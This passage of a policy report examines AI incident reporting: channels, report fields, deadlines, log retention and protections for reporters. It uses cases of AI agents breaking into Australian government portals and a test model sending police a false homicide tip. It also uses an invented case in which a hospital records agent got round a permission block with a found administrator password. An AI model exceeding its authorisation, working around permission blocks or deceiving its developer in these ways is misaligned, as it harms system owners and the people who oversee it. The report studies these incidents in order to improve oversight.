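| From the email's arrival to the sweep that found it | Almost 36 hours | Services Australia, by watching the inbox |
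| From the sweep to confirmation of the flaw | 4 days | Services Australia, by starting its checks before the weekend was over |
| From confirmation to the Prime Minister's office | 4 days | The agencies that already knew |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and the government then took another nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office. A perfect intake channel could therefore have removed only about a quarter of that delay.

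OpenAI accepts that it waited too long and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. But the extra month did not make the account reliable. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while the statement it published 18 days later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Meanwhile, the flaw in the portal stayed open to anyone else who found it.

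The email was a slow channel, but it was much better than none. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it is "better to inform even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

The inbox was slower than its schedule should allow. If staff check an inbox every day at the same time, no message waits more than 24 hours. Either Thursday's check was before 2.42 am, it missed the email, or there was no check that day. A message that arrives at a random moment waits 12 hours on average for a daily check. If staff check only on weekdays, the average wait rises to about 22 hours, and a message that arrives just after Friday's check waits three days.

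Yet Services Australia had people at work at 2.42 am, because its Cyber Security Operation Centre runs around the clock. Analysts there took over part of the investigation on the Monday night, but they had not been watching the address that received the email. The hour was predictable, because 2.42 am in Canberra is 9.42 am the previous day in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Agencies far from California should expect many of these notices at night.

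The wording may also have delayed the response. An email about a "vulnerability" sent to an inbox for tips looks like a researcher's report of a weakness. The cybersecurity team treated it as one and first checked whether the weakness existed. A notice that began "our model broke into your server in June" might have gone straight to the people who handle break-ins.

#### What another channel would have changed

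A web form would have helped only if an answer on it could trigger an alert, for example if every "yes" to "Has anyone already used this flaw to get in?" went to the operations centre. If the form had only fed the same inbox, its reports would have waited for the same sweep.

A telephone call to the operations centre could have started the checks on Thursday morning. Staff needed less than two working days to confirm the flaw once they started, so they might have finished on Friday, four days sooner. The caller could also have answered questions immediately, whereas the agency asked OpenAI no questions for 12 days.

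An on-call officer could have shortened the last stage, when the agency had confirmed the flaw but the Prime Minister's office had not heard about it. The officer would have needed the authority to ring other departments at a weekend and a list of whom to ring.

Albanese blamed OpenAI for its choice of channel as well as its slowness. The criticism of the channel is a little harsh, since outsiders who find a flaw in an organisation's website normally write to the address it provides for such reports. But OpenAI was reporting its own model's conduct, and it had better ways of reaching the government than a stranger. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman earlier in September, and Bot Mutiny reports that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. A company with that kind of access should phone someone as well as send the email, and call again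 if nobody replies within a day.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers companies' reporting obligations in one chapter and escalation and information sharing between agencies in another.

### Five channels compared

The ratings below follow from how each channel works. A badly run portal can easily be slower than a well-run inbox.

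| Channel | Effort for the reporter | Speed | Security | Proof of receipt | Structure of the data | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Low | Depends on when someone looks | Weak unless both sides encrypt | Only with an automatic reply | Free text | Someone has to read every message |
| Web form | Low if the form is short | Like email, unless an answer triggers an alert | Good while the report is in transit | Case number on the screen | Fixed fields | Automatic, using the answers |
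| Secure portal | High the first time, because the reporter needs an account | Like a web form | Best for logs and technical details | A dated record that both sides can see | Fixed fields and files | Automatic |
| Telephone line | Low | Immediate if someone answers | Hard to verify who is calling | Only if the call-taker gives a case number | Whatever the call-taker writes down | Immediate, if the call-taker knows whom to ring |
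| Automated submission | High to build, then almost none | Immediate | Good if the two systems verify each other | Automatic | Uniform, but limited to what the software records | Automatic |

No channel is best in every respect, so a receiving body needs at least two. The most useful pair is a telephone line and a form. The caller gets someone's attention by phone and later fills in the form, which gives investigators a written record with the same fields as every other report.

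A telephone also lets staff report without relying on the company's email or portal account, which they need to be able to do when an agent has got loose inside the developer's network and may be able to read that email or use that account. The receiving body should call back on a number it already holds, because a hoaxer or competitor could call and claim to speak for the developer.

Portals suit companies that report regularly, such as frontier developers. They are a poor choice for people reporting for the first time, because they would have to create an account and perhaps prove their identity before submitting a report. Agencies can solve this for developers by setting up their accounts in advance.

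In automated submission, a developer's monitoring software files the report. This works well for counts and rates, such as the weekly number of blocked attempts to exceed a permission, but badly for new kinds of incident, because software can report only what someone has programmed it to recognise. It can also produce more reports than anyone can read, so it should send them to a database and alert a person only when a number moves outside its usual range.

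### Which channel suits which reporter

For an urgent notice, a developer should telephone first and submit a form or portal entry the same day. A notice is urgent if an agent is still active in someone else's system or if a flaw it used is still open. The caller should be an engineer who knows what happened, with a lawyer on the line if the company insists. If only lawyers call, the recipient's first questions will probably go unanswered.

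An employee who reports without the employer's approval needs a channel that works from a personal phone, without a company account. A web form is usually best. It should give the employee a case number for returning to read and answer questions, because otherwise an investigator can't follow up on an anonymous report. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a separate encrypted tool for whistleblowers that accepts reports in any official EU language. The section "Protecting those who report" covers protections for employees after they report.

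Outside researchers usually report hazards, such as a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. They need to attach evidence, and they want a reply from someone who understands it. A form with encrypted uploads or an email address with a published encryption key can meet both needs. Wei and Heim suggest that hazard reports may need a different system from the one for users and the public, and warn that flaw reports can swamp a system if most are really product complaints. A separate queue for hazards would have helped at Services Australia, where news of an actual break-in arrived in a queue for possible weaknesses.

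Members of the public rarely know which agency is responsible or whether an AI system was involved. They need a short form in plain words, with a telephone number for people who can't or won't use it. The form should begin with what happened to them. It should not require them to name the model behind the product, because they usually can't find out.

### Starting with the people who hear first

Most people will never reach an agency's reporting form, however good it is. In the poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. People may behave differently when a chatbot harms them, but the habit of complaining to the seller is probably hard to change, so it makes sense to collect reports through sellers.

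In AI, the company whose name is on the product is the equivalent of the retailer. It may have bought its model from another company, or use models from several developers. In the invented hospital case, the model's developer hears nothing unless the vendor passes the report on. Each company in the chain therefore needs a way to receive reports and a contact at the next company. Wei and Heim found that some model developers offered no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms did not always record what had happened. China already requires providers of generative AI services to give users a way to report problems.

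In the federal practices, NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise companies to create inbound channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected outsiders. An organisation that traces an intruding agent to an AI company's servers can then alert someone who can stop it. A general customer support address isn't enough, because the first reply may well come from a chatbot.

#### What extra channels add

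Aviation offers some evidence on whether it is worth running several channels. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed.

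That is a far better record than the one for drug side effects. The number of channels can't explain the whole difference, because a bird strike is sudden and often leaves a dent, while a rash or a dizzy spell could have many causes. But the aviation figures show that a secondary channel can bring in both new cases and missing details.

Evidence from medicine also supports this. In an emergency department study, reports from health care staff identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify some. Where the law requires companies to report, they submit most of the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database.

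An AI scheme should therefore put most of its effort into the channel for developers and vendors, which will carry most of the reports, and keep channels that take less work to run open for everyone else. Some incidents will then be reported more than once. Two accounts of the same incident can be valuable when one comes from the developer's logs and the other from the person harmed, so intake staff should keep both and link them under one case number.

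At this stage, a single reporting system with different forms for different groups suits AI better than a separate programme for each group. Few people who report AI incidents belong to a clear profession with its own habits and unions, and one database is easier to search than several. The US drug regulator's MedWatch is a single system of this kind, with different forms for manufacturers, health professionals and consumers. The US Federal Aviation Administration instead runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

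### Where reports go today

The bodies below already receive reports that could involve AI, except the last, which handles physical emergencies and is included for comparison.

| Receiving body | Who reports to it | How reports arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, California | Frontier developers, who must; the public, who may | A reporting mechanism open to both |
| AI Office, EU | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models; whistleblowers | Reports from providers; a separate encrypted tool for whistleblowers |
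| CISA, United States | Federal civilian agencies, which must; others, who may | An operations centre open at all hours, among other routes |
| CERT-In, India's cyber incident agency | Companies and public bodies | Email, telephone or fax |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Organisations that run computer networks | A telephone hotline, website, WeChat, email or fax |
| National Response Center, United States | Anyone with a spill, rail accident or similar emergency to report | A single contact point that forwards reports |

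California's law requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. Cal OES must also ask both groups why an event counts as a critical safety incident, which a developer's lawyer can explain but an ordinary user almost certainly can't. Cal OES would get more from the public if it let people describe the event and left the legal classification to its staff.

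The law also makes developers work out whom to contact in an emergency, when they have the least time to do so. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, presumably because Cal OES cannot arrest anyone or shut down a laboratory. A single emergency number at Cal OES, with staff who know which agency to call, would spare developers that decision without changing who responds.

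Under the EU's postponed reporting duty for high-risk systems, providers will report each incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred, not to the AI Office. One flaw in a recruitment tool could then lead to reports in ten countries, and nobody would see their common cause unless the authorities compared them.

The US federal route was designed for attacks on computer systems. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents affecting their information or systems, even when a contractor manages the system. A CISA alert reproduced in *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts*, a page from NASCUS, an association of state credit union regulators, also directs reports of malware to the operations centre. If an AI agent breaks into a federal website, the agency that owns the site must tell CISA. The agency can do this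 only if it knows about the break-in, and in Australia the agency did not know until the developer told it.

Existing channels are poorly suited to control incidents that don't involve a hack. If an agent moves machinery in a private factory without permission, no federal system is affected, and neither the factory nor the developer has an obvious place to report it. The Indian and Chinese channels also focus mainly on network attacks, although India's rules do require reports of suspicious activity affecting AI systems. Any country that wants reports of control incidents will have to tell companies which of these bodies should receive them.

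### One contact point or several

The US Coast Guard runs the National Response Center as a single contact for several kinds of emergency. According to Wei and Heim, the centre forwards each report to the responsible agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for environmental damage or the Federal Railroad Administration for a railway accident. Someone reporting a leaking tank car therefore does not need to know which agency has jurisdiction.

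The case for a similar AI contact point is strong, because AI incidents cross the boundaries between agencies more often than chemical spills do. OpenAI's statement about Australia lists four affected bodies, two of them federal, one from New South Wales and one from Victoria. OpenAI decided that the case at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its own criterion for disclosure, because the activity there "seemed consistent with public access". A national contact point could have taken one notice covering all four cases and passed it to the three governments. Its staff might also have noticed that the failed attempt at the Institute came immediately before the successful one at Services Australia, which the Institute could not have known from its own logs.

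The number of notices strengthens the case. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It could hardly have known whom to contact at each one, and most will have had no reason to prepare for a message from an AI company.

The main objection is that a single contact point can become a bottleneck. If its staff are slow or don't understand a report, every agency that relies on it learns of the incident late. Forwarding also adds a step where a report can get lost, particularly when each office assumes that another has taken charge. Some people will not use the contact point. An employee who distrusts the government may talk to a non-profit, and a researcher may prefer to deal directly with the developer's engineers.

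These problems are reasons to keep other channels open alongside the contact point. A hospital, for example, should still be able to call the health regulator it already knows. The receiving bodies can then copy each report to a shared register, so the reporter's choice of channel matters less. The developer should also tell the affected organisation directly, without waiting for a government to do so. NIST, NSA and CISA list coordination with affected parties and notification of government as separate practices.

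### A minimum workable design

A country or large agency can set up a usable intake for incident reports with a monitored address, a short form, an urgent line, automatic acknowledgement, a named duty officer and a routing table.

People should be able to find the address by searching for the agency's name and "report AI incident". Staff should check it several times a day, including weekends. If they check every two hours, the average wait falls to one hour.

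The form should fit on one screen and take about five minutes to complete. The most important questions for triage are whether the event is still going on and whether it has already affected anyone outside the company. A "yes" to either should alert the duty officer immediately. The section "What a report contains and when it is due" covers the remaining fields.

The urgent line needs someone to answer it at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes at least five people working 38 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Few AI agencies can justify that for a handful of calls a month. A cheaper option is to share an existing operations centre's line, as long as its staff have a one-page guide to AI incidents and the duty officer's number.

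The automatic acknowledgement should include a case number and the time by which a person will read the report, and repeat the urgent contact number. A bare "thank you for your message" would confirm that the email had arrived, but the sender might think someone was already dealing with the matter. A person should send a second message once the duty officer has read the report.

The duty officer is one named person on a rota, with a deputy. Usually nobody is responsible for a shared inbox, and each person who checks it can assume that a colleague has replied. The duty officer does the triage and needs permission to wake people up, including much more senior people.

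The routing table lists who acts on each kind of report. Below is a sample for a national contact point.

| What the report describes | Who acts first | Who gets a copy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is inside someone else's system now | The cyber agency's operations centre, by telephone | The system's owner; the agent's developer |
| An agent got into a system earlier, and the access has ended | The system's owner, by telephone | The cyber agency |
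| Someone has copied a model's weights without permission | The cyber agency | The national security agency; the AI regulator |
| A person suffered an injury or nearly did | The regulator for that product, such as a medical device authority | The AI regulator |
| Personal data reached someone who should not have it | The data protection authority | The system's owner |
| An agent got past its developer's controls, but affected nobody outside | The AI regulator | The safety institute, if there is one |
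| A researcher has found a hazard, and nothing has happened yet | The model's developer | The AI regulator |
| None of these, or several at once | The duty officer, who picks a lead agency the same day | Every agency that might be responsible |

The Medicare notice would have belonged in the second row of this table. The hospital case would go to the product regulator, with a copy to the AI regulator. If the form mentioned the password, the duty officer would also treat the case as an agent getting past a control.

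Two rules keep forwarded reports from getting lost. The duty officer remains responsible for a report until a named person at the next agency confirms that they have taken it. If nobody confirms within a set time, say two hours for an urgent report, the officer telephones the intended recipient's superior.

A small agency could build all this in a few weeks, mostly from what it already has. Keeping it working through months without a serious report is harder. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies run drills that include reporting, and the bodies that receive the reports should run them too. A simple drill is to send a made-up notice at 3 a.m. on a Saturday and measure how long it takes for a person to read it, and then how long until the right agency knows.

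## What a report contains and when it is due

A duty officer can act only on what a notice contains, and California requires very little. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the relevant section of the RAISE Act, repeats the list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does too, though its duty to report names only the first three items.

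An engineer could write all this in ten minutes. But the list leaves out the model's name, whether the incident is ongoing, whom it has affected and whom to call with questions. A developer can include these facts in its short statement, and the agencies can presumably ask for them on their forms, but the statutes don't require either.

### Longer forms

The European Commission has written two forms. The draft for high-risk systems, *Reporting Template* (2025), has five sections, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The template has fields for the system's registration number in an EU database, its software and firmware versions, and its serial and batch numbers. These fields suit a hospital scanner better than an agent that runs on its vendor's servers. A more useful field records which other authorities have already received a report, and under which law.

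The form for general-purpose models came out on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the voluntary Code of Practice, which act legal summarises as asking for nine items. Seven belong in the first report:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and its victims;
- the chain of events;
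- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or will do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The other two, a root cause analysis and any connected patterns such as earlier near misses, can follow later. A provider that lacks one of the first seven must record that it is missing.

Researchers tend to want reports to include more information. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's approach with the OECD's 29 criteria and with the components that Dixon and Frase propose for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD's criteria cover how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether AI caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. People filing a report can choose among causes such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. CSET's components include technical documents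 such as model cards, which describe a model and its limits, as well as how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can put it right.

The forms also differ on whose harm counts. Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD lets reporters name other groups, such as children or trade unions. In the hospital case, the users are the clerks who run the agent, while the woman whose allergy disappeared from her record has probably never heard of the agent.

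Sidhu and colleagues' own template falls between the short forms and the long ones in length. Its best feature is a set of boxes marked "known", "estimated" and "unknown" beside the dates and the numbers of people affected, which let reporters show when they are guessing. Reporters describe what the system did without explaining why, and enter suspected causes in a separate field. This separation matters because readers can easily mistake an early guess about the cause for an observation once someone has copied it into another document. The template is also meant for users and third parties, but it works less well for them because it requires the model's name and version, which a nurse, for example, would not know.

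### What a reporter can know on the first day

| Field | On the first day | After an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter and contact details | Known | No change |
| Date of detection | Known | No change |
| Date the incident began | Often an estimate | Taken from the logs |
| Whether it is still going on | Usually known; "unknown" is a reason to hurry | Confirmed |
| Product, model and version | Known to the developer; a customer may know only the product | Other models and tools involved |
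| What the system did | The part somebody saw | The full sequence of actions |
| Whom or what it affected | The first cases | A count |
| Action taken so far | Known | Whether it worked |
| Cause | A suspicion at most | Root cause, and which safeguards failed |
| Related events | Rarely known | Results of a search through older logs |
| Whether the event meets a legal definition | Clear for a death, doubtful for deception | A lawyer's or regulator's opinion |

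California's short list therefore includes why the incident qualifies, which is one of the hardest questions to answer, but omits several that anyone could answer immediately.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They choose the day the system returned to normal. But the hospital's vendor could switch its agent off within an hour while the allergy stayed missing for weeks, so a form needs separate dates for the fix and the end of the harm.

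### Staged reports

A staged report lets a company send what it knows now and the rest later. The EU already uses staged reports in NIS2, its cybersecurity law for providers of essential services such as electricity and water. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the NIS2 steps: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than a month after that notification.

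The Code of Practice sets a slower schedule. After the first report, a provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule suits a break-in better than a gradual harm. If a chatbot worsens its users' delusions, nobody can say which day the incident ended, so the updates could go on for years. Providers may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. act legal also says it would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field and a case number on every report, a receiving body can mistake an update for a new incident.

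In the three US states, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, but the reporting rules do not require it to correct an error in the first one. Early accounts can contain errors, as OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal did. A short first report is safe to rely on only if the company must correct it, for example within three days of finding a serious mistake.

### A sample first notice

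The hospital's vendor could send this notice on the day the nurse found the error. All the details are invented.

> **First notice, sent 3 March at 16:30**  
> **Still going on?** The agent is off, but patient records may still contain errors.  
> **What happened:** On 2 March at 21:40, our records agent (version 4.2) hit a permission block at Northfield Hospital. It found an administrator's password and used it to keep merging files. It wrongly merged two patients' files, and one patient's allergy warning disappeared. A nurse noticed in time.  
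> **Harm:** None known. We are checking 212 other merges.  
> **Other customers:** 14 hospitals use this version. We are calling them today.  
> **Cause:** Unknown.  
> **Done so far:** We stopped the agent, copied its logs and settings, then changed the password. The hospital knows.  
> **Next update:** 5 March.  
> **Contact:** Duty engineer, any hour, 555 0142.

The notice is about 120 words long. The password appears early in it, which was not possible in the hospital's own report. The line about 14 other hospitals lets the duty officer act before anyone has found the cause. The notice includes no patient's name, since nobody needs one to act, and no opinion on which law applies.

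### When each clock starts

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, probably postponed) | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement"; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | No starting point given |
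| Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved; for infrastructure and deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough |
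| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The developer discovers that the incident poses that risk |

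A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. It counts only if it is also a serious incident.

These deadlines all run from when an incident is suspected or identified, not from when it occurs. In Illinois, the trigger is a well-founded suspicion. In New York, it is suspicion "or" confirmation, and it is unclear which governs if they fall on different days. In California, it is "discovering" the incident, which could mean noticing the event or recognising that it meets the legal definition.

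These differences can shift a deadline by weeks. Suppose a model deceives its developer on 1 March 2027 in a way that all three states' laws cover. A monitor flags the episode on 20 April, engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief on 22 April, and the company's lawyers confirm it on 6 May. The report would be due by 25 April in Illinois and also in New York, unless New York lets the developer count from its lawyers' decision, which would move the deadline there to 9 May. In California the deadline could fall between 5 May and 21 May. In all three states, the 50 days before the monitor flagged the episode do not count toward the deadline.

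Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible should still send a first report within the two-day deadline. The states would do well to copy this, since it stops a company from delaying the report while its lawyers settle the question.

The guidance also gives a deadline to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission reads as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. For a high-risk system in a hospital, this would keep an incident from going unreported because the vendor did not respond. For AI in medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The ten-day deadline for a death would therefore not apply to a faulty AI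 scanner, which falls under the rules for devices.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

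Like the visa applications, the tip met none of the states' definitions, so no state's reporting deadline would have applied. If California's duty had covered it, Anthropic would have had 15 days from late September, so a report in early October could easily have been on time. That report would have gone to Cal OES, not to the police. Cal OES may, but need not, pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. City police departments are not on that list, so Anthropic could have complied fully without anyone telling the police.

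Even shortening the deadline to 24 hours would have saved only days, because most of the months-long delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

A duty to tell those affected would not have made much difference here either, since Anthropic told the police fairly soon after it found the tip. Such a duty would help more when a company knows about an incident and waits, as OpenAI did before its Medicare email. It would also help when the law requires companies to report only to an agency that may not forward the report.

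Only earlier detection could have closed most of the gap in Philadelphia, but a duty to detect is hard to write. No company can promise to find every incident, and a fine for missing one would partly punish bad luck. Article 55 comes closest to such a duty, because it requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. According to act legal, the Commission also wants providers to track relevant information continuously, before anything has gone wrong, but neither Article 55 nor the Commission sets a time limit for tracking.

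Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for the average time they take to detect an incident, with stricter targets for riskier systems and a response, such as an outside audit, when a company misses its target. Few companies seem ready for this. The same researchers reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them, though the companies may do more than they publish. An average is also a flawed legal test because it includes only the incidents a company has found, so a developer can improve its average by not searching. An auditor could get a more accurate figure by planting harmless fake incidents and timing how long the company takes to detect them.

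A law could instead require anyone who runs agents with access to live websites to review every form, message and payment the agents send within seven days, and to tell the recipient of any unauthorised one within 72 hours. The Philadelphia police would then have heard within ten days, provided that the reviewer recognised the tip as unauthorised. The review is less work than it sounds, because software can extract the outgoing actions and reviewers can skip the rest, which is most of the transcript. A developer with millions of test runs would still need AI to do the first pass, and the review would miss some tips.

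### Which logs to keep

Late detection does less damage if the evidence survives. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out which records an investigator needs after someone attacks an AI agent. They think their description of an agent could also be used when the agent itself causes the incident.

With a simple AI system, one input and one output may explain what went wrong. But an agent's failure develops over many steps, each of which depends on what the agent had read, remembered and received from other software. The hospital case shows how the main records would be useful.

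| Record | What it could show in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Messages and the agent's reasoning text | Whether the agent treated the permission block as a limit or as a fault to work around |
| Every tool the agent used, with the commands and replies | When it opened the settings file and used the password |
| The approvals required and the approvals given | Whether a person was supposed to confirm each merge, and whether anyone did |
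| The account in use, and who delegated the task | That the agent was acting as an administrator, on a clerk's request |
| Data read and changed, with earlier versions | Which files it merged, and what they contained before |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent had passed on the password's location |

Several of these records compare what an agent was allowed to do with what it did. A list of available tools would show only that the agent could open the settings file, not whether it did.

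The law requires much less. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not prescribe fields for tool use, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. They warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. It may also be too short for a sudden one, since Anthropic took longer than that to find its January break-in. The Code of Practice requires providers to keep their documentation for at least five years, but that doesn't help if a company deleted the raw logs before it knew it had an incident.

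Logs are also of little use if the agent can edit them. The hospital's agent had an administrator's password, which might have let it delete the record of its own actions, on purpose or while tidying up. The logs should therefore go to a separate system where the agent has no permission to write or delete. Hoefer notes that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend tamper-resistant logs in their federal practices, along with preserving evidence and reconstructing what the agents did.

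People can also destroy evidence, usually by fixing things. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance includes software updates, configuration changes, edited log files and disabled monitoring tools among such alterations. An engineer cannot leave a dangerous agent running to preserve evidence, but she can stop it, copy the logs and settings, send the first notice and then make the repair. A company that wants to patch its product quickly therefore has a good reason to report early.

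### Logs and privacy

A complete log of the hospital's agent would contain the medical details of every patient whose file it opened. It might also contain the administrator's password, which would give attackers a reason to steal the log. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but nobody knows in advance which log entries an investigator will need.

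Replacing names with codes protects privacy only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data coded this way. A patient with a rare disease and a known admission date is easy to recognise without her name.

Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. They suggest that standardised reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough for each to contain several cases. That is sensible for anything the public will see, but it would remove the most useful details from a notice to investigators, since no list of categories is likely to include "found a password in a settings file". They also raise the risk that someone could attack a company to force it to file a report, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. This is another reason to keep the first notice short and let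 investigators ask for the logs through a secure channel.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. For example, it could keep a list of actions (the time, tool, account and record number) for two years, and the full text for six months in an encrypted store that two people must open together. If an alert were raised, the company would keep the full text for the runs concerned beyond six months. If the hospital discovered a second wrong merge after a year, the list would still show when the agent had merged the files and under whose account. To find out what the files had contained, the investigator would need the hospital's own backups.

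## Protecting those who report

The hospital vendor's sample notice contains two facts that a duty officer needs: the vendor's agent used an administrator's password, and 14 other hospitals run the same version. If the agent had already harmed a patient at one of those hospitals, the patient's lawyer could use both facts to help prove that the product was at fault. The vendor's directors may well be reluctant to put them in writing and send them to a government office.

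### Why people and companies stay silent

The engineer who gave the agent its access worries that her employer may fire her and that other companies may hear why. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that seems to forbid her from telling outsiders anything. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisal is one of the main reasons individuals don't report. The fear persists even in anonymous systems, perhaps because distinctive details in a report can identify its author.

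Companies fear that reporting an incident will lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor often has to establish these facts. A competitor could show the report to the company's customers or use it to learn how the company's safeguards work.

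A report of an unfixed flaw is also useful to attackers. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. Such a system would hold details of many companies' unfixed flaws in one place.

Companies may also deliberately keep fewer incident records if they expect those records to end up in court, according to Wei and Heim. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. People don't always do what they say in surveys, however.

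### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

Reporting systems differ in who learns the reporter's name.

| Type | Who knows the name | Follow-up | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everyone who handles the report | Easy | People stand behind what they write, but may leave out whatever embarrasses them |
| Confidential | Only the receiving body | Possible, if the reporter answers | Staff can question the reporter; others have to trust their judgement |
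| Anonymous | Nobody but the reporter | Impossible, unless the reporter returns to answer questions | Hard to tell a witness from a rival or someone with a grudge |

NASA receives confidential reports from US railway workers and can call them with questions. It said in 2022 that 73% of the reports needed a call for clarification, and that 60% of those calls succeeded. The calls therefore clarified about 44% of all reports, which would have stayed unclear in an anonymous system with no way to ask questions.

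Companies that must report by law can hardly do so anonymously, because the regulator has to know who has complied. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential. A confidential system is usually best for employees who trust the body receiving the reports, with an anonymous route for those who don't.

### How aviation's reporting system works

In October 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and crashed, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash.

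The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but decided that it would work better if NASA received the reports. NASA has done so since April 1976. Its *ASRS Program Briefing* and the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the process:

1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. A strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
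2. Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix it.
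4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, as a receipt. It keeps no copy, removes all other identifying details and destroys the original report.
6. Reports that analysts have selected for fuller study go into a public database.

An ASRS report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous once NASA has returned the strip.

The reporter gets two separate protections. The first covers the report: except for crimes and accidents, the FAA may not use it, or any information derived from it, to punish anyone. The second covers the penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from an air traffic controller, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

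- the violation was inadvertent;
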